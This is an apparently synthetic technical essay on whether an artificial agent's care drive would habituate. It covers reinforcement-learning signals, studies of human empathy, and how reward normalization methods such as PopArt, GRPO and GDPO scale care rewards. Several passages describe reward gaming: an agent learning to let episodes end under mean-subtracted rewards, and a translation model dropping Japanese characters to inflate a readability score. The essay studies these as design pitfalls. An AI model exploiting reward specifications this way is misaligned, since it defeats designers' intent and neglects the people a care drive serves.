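# Would an artificial care drive habituate? Adaptive rewards, homeostatic drives and learned concern

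## What it would mean for an artificial care drive to habituate

A care drive is any part of an artificial agent that makes another's welfare influence the agent's behaviour. Researchers have proposed several designs, many of them modelled on human or animal motivation. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that machines working in eldercare or disaster response will need a motive of their own to preserve people's well-being, and that present systems have none.

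Human concern, the usual model for artificial care, often weakens with repetition. Someone who looks at many photographs of injuries tends to react less to the later ones, and psychologists call this habituation. Whether an artificial care drive would weaken too is an open question. Several standard techniques for training agents also shrink a signal that keeps repeating, but they do so for engineering reasons, and a smaller signal does not always mean the agent helps less.

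### An agent with food and a hungry partner

The technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a simple setting that illustrates all of it, based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One simulated agent has food, while its partner has none and cannot act. Each has either high or low energy. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent with the food acts to raise it. At each step, that agent can either eat or pass the food to its partner. The episode ends if either of them stays low for ten steps in a row.

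The agent's policy is the rule that determines whether it eats the food or passes it in a given situation. Reward is the number the agent receives after acting, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time. In a simplified version of the experiment, suppose that the agent is well fed, the partner is hungry, and passing the food brings a reward of 1 while eating it brings 0. Each encounter also stands alone, so there are no later rewards to add.

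The agent keeps a value estimate, a learned prediction of the total future reward from a situation or an action. For passing food it starts at 0. The first time the agent passes, it gets 1 where it predicted 0, and the difference is the prediction error. If the agent then moves its estimate halfway towards what it got, the estimate becomes 0.5 and the next prediction error is 0.5; after that come 0.25 and 0.125, and by the tenth pass the error is about 0.002. The reward was 1 every time. In tasks that run over many steps, what the agent "got" also includes the predicted value of the situation it lands in, so the general formula is

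$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $V$ the value estimate, $s$ the situation, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Many training methods, including the one Yoshida and Man used, change the policy according to an action's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the average alternative. While the agent still passes and eats equally often, its average score is 0.5, so passing has an advantage of +0.5 and training pushes the policy towards it. Once the agent passes 99 times in 100, the average is 0.99 and the advantage of passing has shrunk to 0.01. So repetition has driven two internal quantities, the prediction error and the advantage, almost to zero in an agent that now feeds its partner nearly every time.

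In Yoshida and Man's experiment, an agent whose reward depended only on its own energy hardly ever passed food, even when it could observe its partner's energy. It began to help, and both agents stayed alive through long episodes, only when Yoshida and Man added the partner's hunger to the agent's own drive with a coupling weight of 0.5, so that the partner's need counted half as much as its own. At least in this setting, then, information about a partner's suffering was not enough to create a care drive.

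### Where designers can put the concern

The simplest place to put a care drive is in the reward. A designer can add a term for another's welfare, or have the agent work out what that term should be. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, treats inverse reinforcement learning as a step towards machine care of this sort. The agent watches a person, infers the reward that would explain the person's behaviour, and adopts it. A robot that sees someone reaching for a coffee cup should then work to get that person the coffee, though a careless implementation might have it get coffee for itself. Christian doubts that care is only this, since looking after a child often means refusing what the child asks for.

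Concern can also take the form of an internal need. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that animals, unlike the agents in the textbook picture, are not given rewards by their environment, and that a hamburger is worth more to a hungry animal. They favour an older idea, the homeostatic drive, which is a motivation that grows as an internal variable moves away from a target, called the set point, and yields reward as the variable moves back. Yoshida and Man's proposal extends such a drive to the partner's energy. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope to do without such an explicit link. In their view, agents that can suffer damage and die would come to protect others because their own future options depend on those others. So far they have offered an argument and an outline of a framework, but no trained agent.

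If the AI systems most people use have any concern, it is a learned disposition, a stable tendency stored in a trained network's weights. The standard way to instil one is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Christian's account, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns from their choices to predict what people will prefer, and a dialogue system then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The scoring stops when training ends, so any considerate behaviour the system shows afterwards comes from its weights and the current conversation.

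These forms overlap in practice. In Yoshida and Man's agent, a need generates the reward, the reward trains a policy, and the trained policy can then run without further reward. A weakening in one part may not affect the others. Shrinking the reward doesn't affect an agent whose training is over. A weakening internal need changes behaviour immediately only if the policy takes that need as an input. A network that carries information from step to step, as Yoshida and Man's does, could in principle react differently to the tenth hungry partner than to the first without any change in its weights. These are inferences from how the parts connect, and they don't show how often such changes happen.

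### The criteria for habituation

Habituation is a decline in a behavioural response that results from repeated stimulation and not from tired muscles or dulled senses. This definition comes from Rankin and colleagues' 2009 revision of the first list of habituation's behavioural characteristics, which Thompson and Spencer drew up in 1966. A scoping review, *Habituation to pain*, traces the first research description of habituation to 1887 and notes that various fields have called it adaptation, extinction or fatigue.

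Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, set out the ten characteristics on the 2009 list. Four of them do most of the work in telling habituation from other declines:

- The response falls with repetition until it levels off.
- It recovers, at least partly, if the stimulus stays away for a while. This is spontaneous recovery.
- The decline is to some degree specific to the stimulus, so a different stimulus of the same type gets a stronger response.
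- After some other stimulus intervenes, the response to the original one rises again. This is dishabituation.

Specificity and dishabituation are easy to confuse. If the agent has stopped responding to one hungry partner but responds to a newcomer, the decline in its response was specific to the first partner. If it then starts feeding the first partner again, the newcomer has dishabituated it.

Some of the remaining characteristics would matter in a machine that looks after people. Weak stimuli habituate faster than strong ones, and very intense stimuli may not habituate noticeably at all. Frequent stimulation speeds up both the decline and the recovery. If a care drive followed the same pattern, it would stop responding to mild, constant needs well before it stopped responding to emergencies, which would be a problem in a carer. This is conjecture, since an artificial drive need not share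 every characteristic on the list. It is more reassuring that the response levels off. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, a teaching summary of the 1966 list, gives the usual curve as a negative exponential, steep at first and then flat, and the flat part can lie well above zero.

### People and repeated suffering

Preis, Kröner-Herwig and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Correlates of Empathy with Pain Show Habituation Effects*, analysed brain scans of 62 students who had looked at pictures of hands in 128 trials, divided into four runs of about ten minutes. Half the pictures showed a device pressing painfully on a finger, and the other half showed the same scene with the pressing part removed. After each picture, the student rated the person's pain from 0 to 10. For each run, the researchers subtracted the brain's response to the harmless pictures from its response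 to the painful ones, so that boredom or tiredness affecting both would cancel out.

The difference shrank over the four runs in several regions, including parts of the insula and cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with both feeling pain and seeing others in pain. But the ratings barely changed, with an average slope of −0.08 points per run that was not significantly different from zero. Preis and colleagues suggest that rating someone's pain depends more on opinion than on feeling, and that an opinion, once formed, can stay the same while the feeling fades. However, students whose ratings did fall tended to show a larger decline in the right insula.

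This is good evidence of decline with repetition but weaker evidence of habituation in the strict sense, because the study did not retest the students after a rest or switch to a different injury. The students also had no way to help anyone. Ratings are not always this steady, either. Ratings of other people's social pain fell over time in *A causal and dissociable role for the right inferior frontal gyrus*, a 2026 brain-stimulation study, though it is unclear whether habituation was the reason.

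A second line of research looks at wrongdoing. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reported seven experiments with 3,301 participants, who judged a transgression less severely after seeing the same description of it several times. Laboratory sessions fit the repetitions into minutes, so for *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted 607 American adults five headlines a day for 15 days. Eight of the headlines were invented reports of corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. In a final survey on day 16, participants rated how unethical the behaviour was, from 0 to 100, in these eight headlines and eight new ones. Counting that survey, they had seen each of the original eight 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

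Repeated wrongdoings received an average rating of 79.40, and new ones 80.85. The gap is about half of what comparable laboratory studies had found, and participants still judged both kinds harshly. Early repetitions lowered ratings more than later ones. On the fitted curve, the rating falls by 0.80 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views, or a little over two points between one view and sixteen. Lower anger accounted for most of the explained part of the effect, although this kind of statistical analysis cannot prove that it was the cause. Participants gave their ratings a day or more after the last text, so the decline had not reversed overnight. That fits the long-term habituation on the 2009 list, but it fits a lasting change of opinion equally well.

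The dulling seems to be tied to the transgression itself, since changing who reports it does not restore the response. The online supplement to later work by Brady and Effron, *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, describes two experiments that tested this. In one, 1,003 people read about the same transgression in headlines from different news outlets and still judged it more leniently than a new one (68.65 against 70.52). In the other, different social-media users appeared to share the story, and the 807 participants again judged the repeated transgression more leniently (72.58 against 75.67).

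Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, propose that repetition dulls feelings but can also signal that a transgression is notorious, which increases condemnation. In their third experiment, they told participants that each repeated transgression had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Participants' feelings still faded with repetition, but their condemnation no longer fell. As in the scanner study, where pain ratings held steady, an emotional response declined while a considered judgement did not. Neither study shows whether repetition affects helping, because participants had no chance to help.

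### Other reasons a response might fall

When an agent feeds its partner less often than before, the most benign explanation is satiation rather than habituation. The partner's need has been met, so the agent is right to stop, and its motivation will return when the need does. Animal researchers have struggled to separate the two, because a rat that works less and less for water over a session might just be less thirsty. Lloyd and colleagues avoid this problem by using stimuli that aren't consumed. Animals will work to switch on a light, and their effort drops within a session although there is no thirst or hunger to satisfy. With food, researchers can distinguish habituation from satiation by changing the stimulus. People who have slowed down on one food start again when given a different one, and television can have the same effect, which a full stomach would not explain.

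Unlearning, which psychologists call extinction, happens when the reward that used to follow stops coming. Pavlov's dog salivated at the sound of a metronome that had predicted food, and stopped after the metronome had sounded many times without food. In the worked example, if passing food no longer brought a reward, the value estimate would fall from 1 towards 0, and the policy would eventually change to match. A pause does not distinguish extinction from habituation, because responses lost through extinction also partly recover after one. But if the response weakens while the reward for helping still arrives as it always did, extinction is not the explanation.

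Avoidance can also look like declining concern. An agent that finds another's distress unpleasant can reduce the unpleasantness by helping or by leaving. If it tends to leave, it may still respond at full strength whenever it cannot look away. Overload occurs when the agent faces more need than it has the food, time or computing capacity to meet, so it responds less to each sufferer. This decline depends on the number of simultaneous demands, and the response should return as soon as the load lightens, whether or not the sufferers are familiar.

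Lasting drift is probably the most serious of these for an artificial system. Further training on another task, for example, could alter the weights so that the disposition to help weakens and stays weak. Neither rest nor a new partner reverses drift. Long-term habituation can also last for weeks, so a short recovery period may not distinguish the two.

Compassion fatigue is the human condition people most often raise in this connection. It is a loss of empathy and energy among people, such as nurses and teachers, whose work continually exposes them to others' distress. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Kindergarten teachers' compassion fatigue*, describe rival accounts that attribute it to a reduced ability to empathize, a reduced motivation to do so, or both. *Measurement of compassion fatigue in animal health care professionals* lists definitions that equate it with burnout, secondary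 trauma or emotional exhaustion. The condition may well include some habituation, but it is too mixed to serve as the template for what might go wrong in a machine.

### The repeated-need test

A direct test would repeatedly expose the agent to the same level of need in its partner. In the food-sharing setting, every trial would begin with a well-fed agent and an equally hungry partner, and the agent would always lose as much by passing the food and receive the same reward for it. Starting the partner hungry each time rules out satiation, and keeping the reward in place rules out unlearning. The agent should have only one partner and no way of leaving. The experimenter would then record how often the agent passes food on the first, tenth and hundredth trials.

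The test also needs a baseline with a partner who is not hungry, for the same reason that Preis and colleagues needed harmless pictures. One of Yoshida and Man's agents had a drive that included its partner's hunger, but it could not see the partner's energy, and it learned to pass food often whether or not the partner needed any. Because this agent was not responding to need, it had no response that could habituate. A second agent, with the same drive and a view of the partner's energy, learned to pass food when that energy was low, so the test would be meaningful for an agent of this kind.

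If helping declines, the next step is to let the agent rest and then present the same need again, followed by a new partner with an equal need and then the original partner. The response has habituated if helping recovers at these points. If helping stays low, either the response has drifted or the rest was too short.

Time alone partly restores an animal's response, but a trained network that is switched off for a week is unchanged when it is switched back on. A running network recovers only if something inside it changes in the meantime, such as a memory that clears, a running average that moves back, or an internal need that builds up again. The sensible equivalent of rest for a machine is therefore a period of ordinary operation without the suffering, and experimenters would have to state what they let run and what they reset. Otherwise, a system could pass or fail the recovery stage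 merely because of how someone restarted it.

No published experiment appears to have put an artificial care drive through this procedure. For now, an answer about any particular design has to come from its equations and from experiments on related questions, and both tend to concern internal signals. A signal can decline without changing behaviour, because the agent chooses by comparing options. Suppose that repetition cuts the value the agent assigns to feeding its partner from 1 to 0.5, and that the agent always picks the option with the higher value. If the alternative is eating when already full, worth 0, the agent goes on feeding its partner every time. If the alternative is worth 0.7, the same decline makes it stop. Recording only the signal would not distinguish the two cases, and recording only behaviour would miss the decline in the first. The test therefore has to record both,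 and to repeat the need while something else competes for the agent's effort.

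## Reward normalization and the strength of the care signal

Training programs routinely rescale rewards by their recent average and spread to keep learning stable. The effect can resemble habituation, because an event that happens all the time lowers the average and then barely differs from it. Whether an agent would help less as a result depends on what the program rescales. Rescaling the whole reward preserves the designer's trade-off between care and other goals, unless the agent can shorten or prolong an episode. Rescaling only the care reward changes that trade-off, but doesn't steadily reduce the weight given to care.

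### Why training programs rescale rewards

A neural network learns by small corrections that grow with its error. A very large reward can therefore produce a correction that wrecks what the network already knows, while a tiny one produces almost no learning. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem in Atari video games, where rewards in Pong run from −1 to +1 but eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600. DQN, the earlier agent that the paper improves on, clipped every reward to between −1 and +1, which made it pursue the number of rewards instead of their sum. Clipping a care reward in this way would make the penalty for a death no larger than the penalty for a bruise.

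Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced the cut with running statistics. Let $Y_t$ be the latest target, meaning the total future reward that the value estimate should have predicted. The program keeps a running mean $\mu$ and a running mean square $\nu$, and gets the standard deviation $\sigma$ from them:

$$\mu_t = (1-\beta)\mu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t, \qquad \nu_t = (1-\beta)\nu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{\nu_t - \mu_t^2}.$$

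The network then learns to predict $(Y_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the statistics average over more past targets. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) sets $\beta$ to 0.001, so the statistics reflect roughly the last thousand targets.

Changing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would normally change the value estimate, because the same network output would represent a different amount of reward. The method, called PopArt, prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time, so that every prediction is unchanged when converted back into ordinary reward. An agent that acts by comparing value estimates therefore makes the same choices before and after the statistics change, and only the size of later corrections differs.

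The formula can obscure the severity of a rare disaster. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that a normalized target can never exceed $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ in magnitude, which is about 100 when $\beta$ is 0.0001. If every target has been 0 until the first bad one arrives, its normalized value is about −100 whether the raw value is −1 or −1,000, because the target is divided by a spread that already includes it. In an agent whose policy learns from normalized scores, the first policy update would be equally strong for a bruise and for a death. The value estimate, converted back to the original scale, would still reflect the difference.

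Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, extended the method to a single agent learning many games, with a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. Without this normalization, games with large or frequent rewards dominated learning. The agent's median score on 57 Atari games rose from 59.7% to 110.7% of a human player's, and from 0.3% to 107.0% when rewards were unclipped. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) also used PopArt for all its agents because it led to higher rewards. Some of these agents had a "social value orientation", a target angle that sets the balance between an agent's own reward and other agents' rewards.

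### Shifting and scaling the whole reward

Many language models now train with group normalization instead. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each of them, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Let the score be $r = r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{care}}$, where $w$ is the designer's weight on care. If every score changes from $r$ to $ar + b$, with $a$ positive, the mean becomes $a \cdot \operatorname{mean}(r) + b$, the standard deviation becomes $a \cdot \operatorname{std}(r)$, and each $A_i$ stays the same. One unit of care is still worth $w$ task points. So if distress has become common and the average score has fallen, the choice between relieving distress and ignoring it does not change. The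 overall scale of a reward often matters little even without normalization. *Return-based Scaling* reports that Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's parameters, seems to cancel much of the effect of scale when the network predicts a single value.

GRPO divides the scores in each group of answers by that group's own spread, so a prompt whose answers differ between rescue and neglect gets no more weight in training than one whose answers differ in punctuation. It also amplifies chance differences where the spread is small. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in each prompt's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. Dividing by the spread doesn't change the ranking of the answers to any one prompt. But it doesn't rescale terms outside the score, so GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the original model has relatively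 more influence when the spread is large.

The exception is programs that subtract an average from the reward at every step, in tasks where the agent influences the number of steps. Ignoring discounting, adding a constant $b$ to the reward at each of $T$ steps adds $bT$ to the total, which is the same for all policies only if $T$ is. In the food-sharing setting, an episode ends when the partner has been hungry for ten steps in a row. Suppose the reward is −1 for every step on which the partner is hungry. An agent that leaves a hungry partner unfed collects −10 before the episode ends. An attentive agent whose partner is hungry on one step in ten collects −100 over 1,000 steps, so neglect scores higher. Subtracting a running mean of −0.5 adds 0.5 to every step, which changes the totals to −5 for the neglectful agent and +400 for the attentive one, so the attentive agent scores higher.

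Subtracting a running mean from the reward can also work against the partner. Suppose the reward is +1 for every step on which the partner is fed, and the running mean settled at 0.9 while conditions were good. Conditions then worsen, and even the best care keeps the partner fed only half the time. Until the mean catches up, 1,000 steps of care total −400, while neglect that ends the episode after ten steps totals −9. An agent trained on these rewards would learn to let the episode end. GRPO avoids the problem when each answer has a single score, because it subtracts the mean once per answer rather than once per step.

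### Normalizing the care reward on its own

Task points and care penalties rarely come in the same units, which is a reason to give each its own mean and standard deviation. Let the care reward be −1 for each distress event that the agent leaves unrelieved and 0 otherwise, and let such events make up a fraction $p$ of cases. The mean is $-p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

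$$z_{\text{event}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad z_{\text{no event}} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

| Share of cases with an unrelieved event | Score of an event | Score of no event | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9.95 | 0.10 | 10.05 |
| 50% | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | −0.33 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 99% | −0.10 | 9.95 | 10.05 |

The agent's incentive to relieve distress is the gap between its scores for relieved and unrelieved events. As distress spreads from 1% to 90% of cases, this gap falls fivefold, then rises to a third of its starting value. The score for an unrelieved event shrinks about thirtyfold over the same range, so an engineer who logged only that score might conclude that the agent was ceasing to care. When distress is the norm, most of the incentive comes from the large positive score for relieving it, since leaving it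 unrelieved brings only a small penalty.

The fall in the gap can still change behaviour. If the task reward has its own fixed scale, on which ignoring someone's distress brings a gain of 2.5, training favours relief when unrelieved events make up 1% or 90% of cases, but favours the task when they make up half. This follows from the formulas, assuming the running statistics have had time to settle at each frequency, but no experiment appears to have tested it directly.

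This pattern partly resembles habituation. As the frequency of distress rises from 1% to 50%, the incentive weakens, and it recovers after a quiet period. Above 50%, the incentive grows with frequency, which a habituating response would not do. Also unlike habituation, the decline isn't specific to a stimulus. One running average covers everybody, so a newcomer's distress would count no more than a familiar partner's. Keeping separate expectations for each event would change this behavior. Like any change to the reward, the effect matters only while training continues.

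Group normalization gives different numbers because it has no memory beyond the current group. In a group of eight answers, the gap is between about 1.9 and 2.8 whenever the answers differ at all, so a rare event never gets the tenfold score. Rarity instead means that fewer groups carry any signal. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group contains both values of a two-valued reward as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the group size. With eight answers, that is 8% at $p = 0.01$, 99% at $p = 0.5$ and 57% at $p = 0.9$. In the remaining groups, all the answers score the same on care, so the care advantage is zero.

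### Adding first or normalizing first

A program that trains on several rewards can compute the advantage by adding the rewards and normalizing the sum, as GRPO does, or by normalizing each reward and adding the results. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) analysed the difference in *MO-GRPO*. For uncorrelated rewards, adding first gives each reward a correlation with the advantage of $\sigma_i/\sigma$, its standard deviation divided by the sum's. Normalizing first gives each of $K$ rewards a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$. If a care penalty of 1 applies in 1% of cases and the task reward has a standard deviation of 1, adding first gives the care reward a correlation of about 0.10 with the advantage, so it accounts for 1% of the variance. Normalizing first makes care and task account for half each.

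The imbalance can ruin training. Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model stopped using Japanese characters altogether, because text without them contains no difficult Japanese words. When the rewards were normalized separately, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. A judge model preferred these translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO translations. If care were the low-variance reward, it could suffer as accuracy did here.

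Adding the rewards before normalizing them can still reflect the designer's priorities. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show that, with the statistics held fixed, adding first follows the chosen weights $w$, while separate normalization follows $w/\sigma$. They note that the right choice depends on what the weights are meant to represent. If a designer judges one distress event to be worth ten task points and sets $w = 10$, adding first preserves that exchange rate. With separate running statistics, the rate becomes about 100 when events occur in 1% of cases and drops to 20 if they spread to half of all cases. Separate normalization keeps a rare care reward from having too little influence, but makes its worth depend on how often distress events occur.

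If a care term is added to the main reward before normalization, it can be amplified when the main reward doesn't vary. For example, if every answer in a group fails the task, normalization stretches any small differences in the care term to the full spread. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents given a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. This reward could change an episode's total by only a limited amount, but normalization across steps amplified it to a magnitude between 7 and 9. Varying its weight over a tenfold range made no consistent difference, and training collapsed at every setting. A modest care term could likewise have a negligible effect in one group and be the only reward that affects training in the next.

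### GDPO and its results

The best-known method of normalizing rewards separately for language models is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object to GRPO mainly because it adds rewards before normalizing them, which erases distinctions. With two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, GRPO assigns −0.71 and +0.71 if one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward. It assigns the same two numbers if the other answer earns both rewards. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding, so the numbers in the second case become −1.41 and +1.41. It then normalizes across the whole batch to keep the overall size stable. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove a similar result for rewards on a continuous scale: if the competing answers are held fixed, GRPO cannot distinguish two combinations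 of rewards with the same total.

Rewards that are normalized separately can still cancel each other. If each answer either completes the task or relieves the distress but never does both, one normalized reward is the negative of the other. With equal weights they sum to zero, so every answer has an advantage of zero.

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model learns to invoke outside software. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and the other, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required format. Averaged over five runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. For a model twice that size, the gains were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. When they tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation,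 the smaller model learned correctness about as well as before. However, none of its outputs were correctly formatted, so leaving a signal unscaled does not guarantee that a model will learn it.

In mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On a set of competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and exceeded the length limit in 6.5% and 10.8% of responses respectively. With both methods, the model learned the easy length reward first, at the expense of correctness. Cutting the weight on length to three quarters or a half made little difference, and only a cut to a quarter clearly relaxed the constraint. An agent might similarly learn sympathetic phrasing long before it learned to relieve anyone's distress, whatever weights its designer chose.

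Other groups have since adopted the method. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used it to balance faithfulness and readability in programs that reproduce music. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy gain of 2% over GRPO on questions about images.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a care drive, in which a language model was trained to talk with a simulated dementia patient. The simulator labeled the patient's distress from 0 to 3. The caregiver trained with GRPO scored 0.67 for quality of care and committed serious safety violations in 11.5% of test conversations, compared with 0.74 and 7.6% for the one trained with GDPO. This suggests that normalizing rewards separately, as GDPO does, can work well for care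 rewards in practice, although the experiment did not vary how common distress was.

Song and colleagues found that standardizing distress scores can also penalize harmless replies. Their reward for each turn is the fall in distress since the previous one, which is often 0. If one reply out of eight lowers distress and the other seven leave it unchanged, those seven each receive about −0.35. The team scored replies by rank instead, which shrinks the penalty to −0.14. This change alone raised care quality from 0.74 to 0.77. But rank ignores how much distress falls, so a reply that calms a screaming patient can score the same as one that slightly cheers a quiet patient.

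### Corrections for rare and nearly mastered rewards

Zheng and colleagues measure a reward's influence on a batch as the sum of its squared advantages, and show that even with GDPO this is proportional to the share of groups in which the reward varies. In their mathematics runs, the length reward had 31–46% of the correctness reward's influence at step 40, but less than 4% late in training, when nearly all responses were short enough. A care reward that the agent almost always satisfies would lose influence in the same way.

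DARA compensates for rewards that vary in fewer groups than others do. For each reward, it divides the highest share of varying groups among all the rewards by that reward's own share, then multiplies the reward's advantages by the square root of the result, up to a cap of 5. On one model, DARA reached 99% compliance with the length limit after 50 or 56 steps, depending on the version, compared with 142 for GDPO. It can't help with a failure that never appears in the batch, because a reward that doesn't vary in any group gets no boost.

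Some other GDPO variants would further weaken the signal from a mastered care reward. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) weights each reward by its remaining distance from the maximum. *SAW* (2026) uses each reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, which also shrinks as success becomes routine. If relief earns 1 and neglect 0, that ratio is 1 for an agent that helps half the time and 0.1 for one that helps in 99% of cases. These methods deliberately shift effort to what the agent still does badly. That is sensible for arithmetic but risky for care if training on other goals continues and the down-weighted reward was maintaining a considerate habit. It is conjecture that the habit would erode. *CorrGRPO* (2026) does not have this problem, because applying it to GDPO multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same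 positive number.

Correcting for overlap between rewards can reverse the care signal. Olaleye and colleagues remove the correlation between normalized rewards before adding them, so that shared variation doesn't count twice. They prove that, with weights of 1 and 0.3, this method trains the model to reduce the lower-weighted reward whenever the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where the two rewards were nearly identical, the format reward, which had the lower weight, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A care reward could be reversed in the same way if it has the lower weight and usually rises and falls with task success.

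### Keeping the strength of care fixed

A designer who wants care to have a constant worth can measure the mean and standard deviation of the care reward once, on representative data, and never update them. One distress event is then worth the same number of points however common distress becomes. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues similarly divide length by an average computed in advance from the training data.

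Hessel and colleagues considered it impossible to normalize rewards in advance because their size and frequency change as an agent improves. A fixed divisor that suits a beginner may make an expert's corrections too large or too small. Rare events also make the initial measurement unreliable. If they occur in 1% of cases, a sample of 100 contains none 37% of the time, and the measured standard deviation is then zero.

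The alternative is to leave care out of the normalization and add it afterwards at a fixed size. Song and colleagues did this for safety. If a conversation contains a serious violation, a fixed penalty replaces its whole normalized score. Their ordinary scores are five ranks between −1 and 1, so any penalty above 5 puts every violation below every safe conversation. Adding this veto to GDPO cut violations from 7.6% to 2.8%, but care quality fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Combining the veto with rank scoring and turn-by-turn distress rewards cut violations to 2.1% and raised care quality to 0.82.

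A softer penalty, added to the task score instead of replacing it, needs careful tuning. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tested five weights between 100 and 1,000 for a penalty on missing a required end state. The lowest gave the agent too little signal to learn the requirement, and the highest destabilized training. When Zheng and colleagues fixed the weight on length at five times that on correctness, over-long responses fell from 4.2% to 3.1%, but accuracy dropped from 48.0% to 46.8%. Fixing the care term also doesn't guarantee that its weight relative to task performance stays fixed if the task score is normalized. If the answers differ by only a hundredth of a task point, normalization scales that difference up as if it were a large one, and it can outweigh a care term that the designer thought was large.

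*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the penalty weight automatically. The designer sets a maximum rate of violations, and the weight rises while the rate is above that limit and falls while it is below. In a grid world where agents had to avoid lava and keep their batteries charged, with a limit of 1% for each kind of violation, the method was more stable when the rewards were normalized separately than when their sum was normalized. For a care drive, the designer would have to state how much unrelieved distress is acceptable, and the pressure to help would ease whenever distress was below that level.

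Conditioning makes one reward count only when another condition holds, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much of one reward should offset a loss of the other. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but over-long responses also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A designer could likewise give task rewards only when the agent has left no distress unrelieved. Ignoring distress would then always forfeit the task reward, however common distress became. But an agent that could not yet relieve distress would earn no task reward either, and would have little to learn from.

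## Rewards for novelty and for beating expectations

Normalization can shrink a reward when an event becomes common in training, regardless of who is involved. Other rewards shrink because the agent has encountered the same thing before, which is closer to how people habituate. One is the novelty bonus, which engineers use to make agents explore. Another counts only the amount by which an outcome exceeds what the agent expected. A care drive made entirely of novelty bonuses would fade by design. The effect of subtracting an expectation depends on which expectation the designer chooses, and one common choice leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

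### Paying for the unfamiliar

An agent that explores at random may never find a reward that lies hundreds of steps away. The usual remedy is an extra reward for reaching situations it has seldom met. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives the classic version, in which the program counts encounters:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth time.

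Suppose a designer rewards relieving suffering with this bonus only. Ignoring the sufferer and continuing with a task earns 0.2. Relief earns more than the task for the first 24 encounters and the same amount at the 25th. After that the task earns more, even if the hundredth sufferer is in as much pain as the first. Behaviour would change somewhat later, because value estimates lag behind the reward. If each relief also earns a constant 1, the total reward for relief falls from 2 to 1.1 over a hundred encounters, but it is always more than the task earns.

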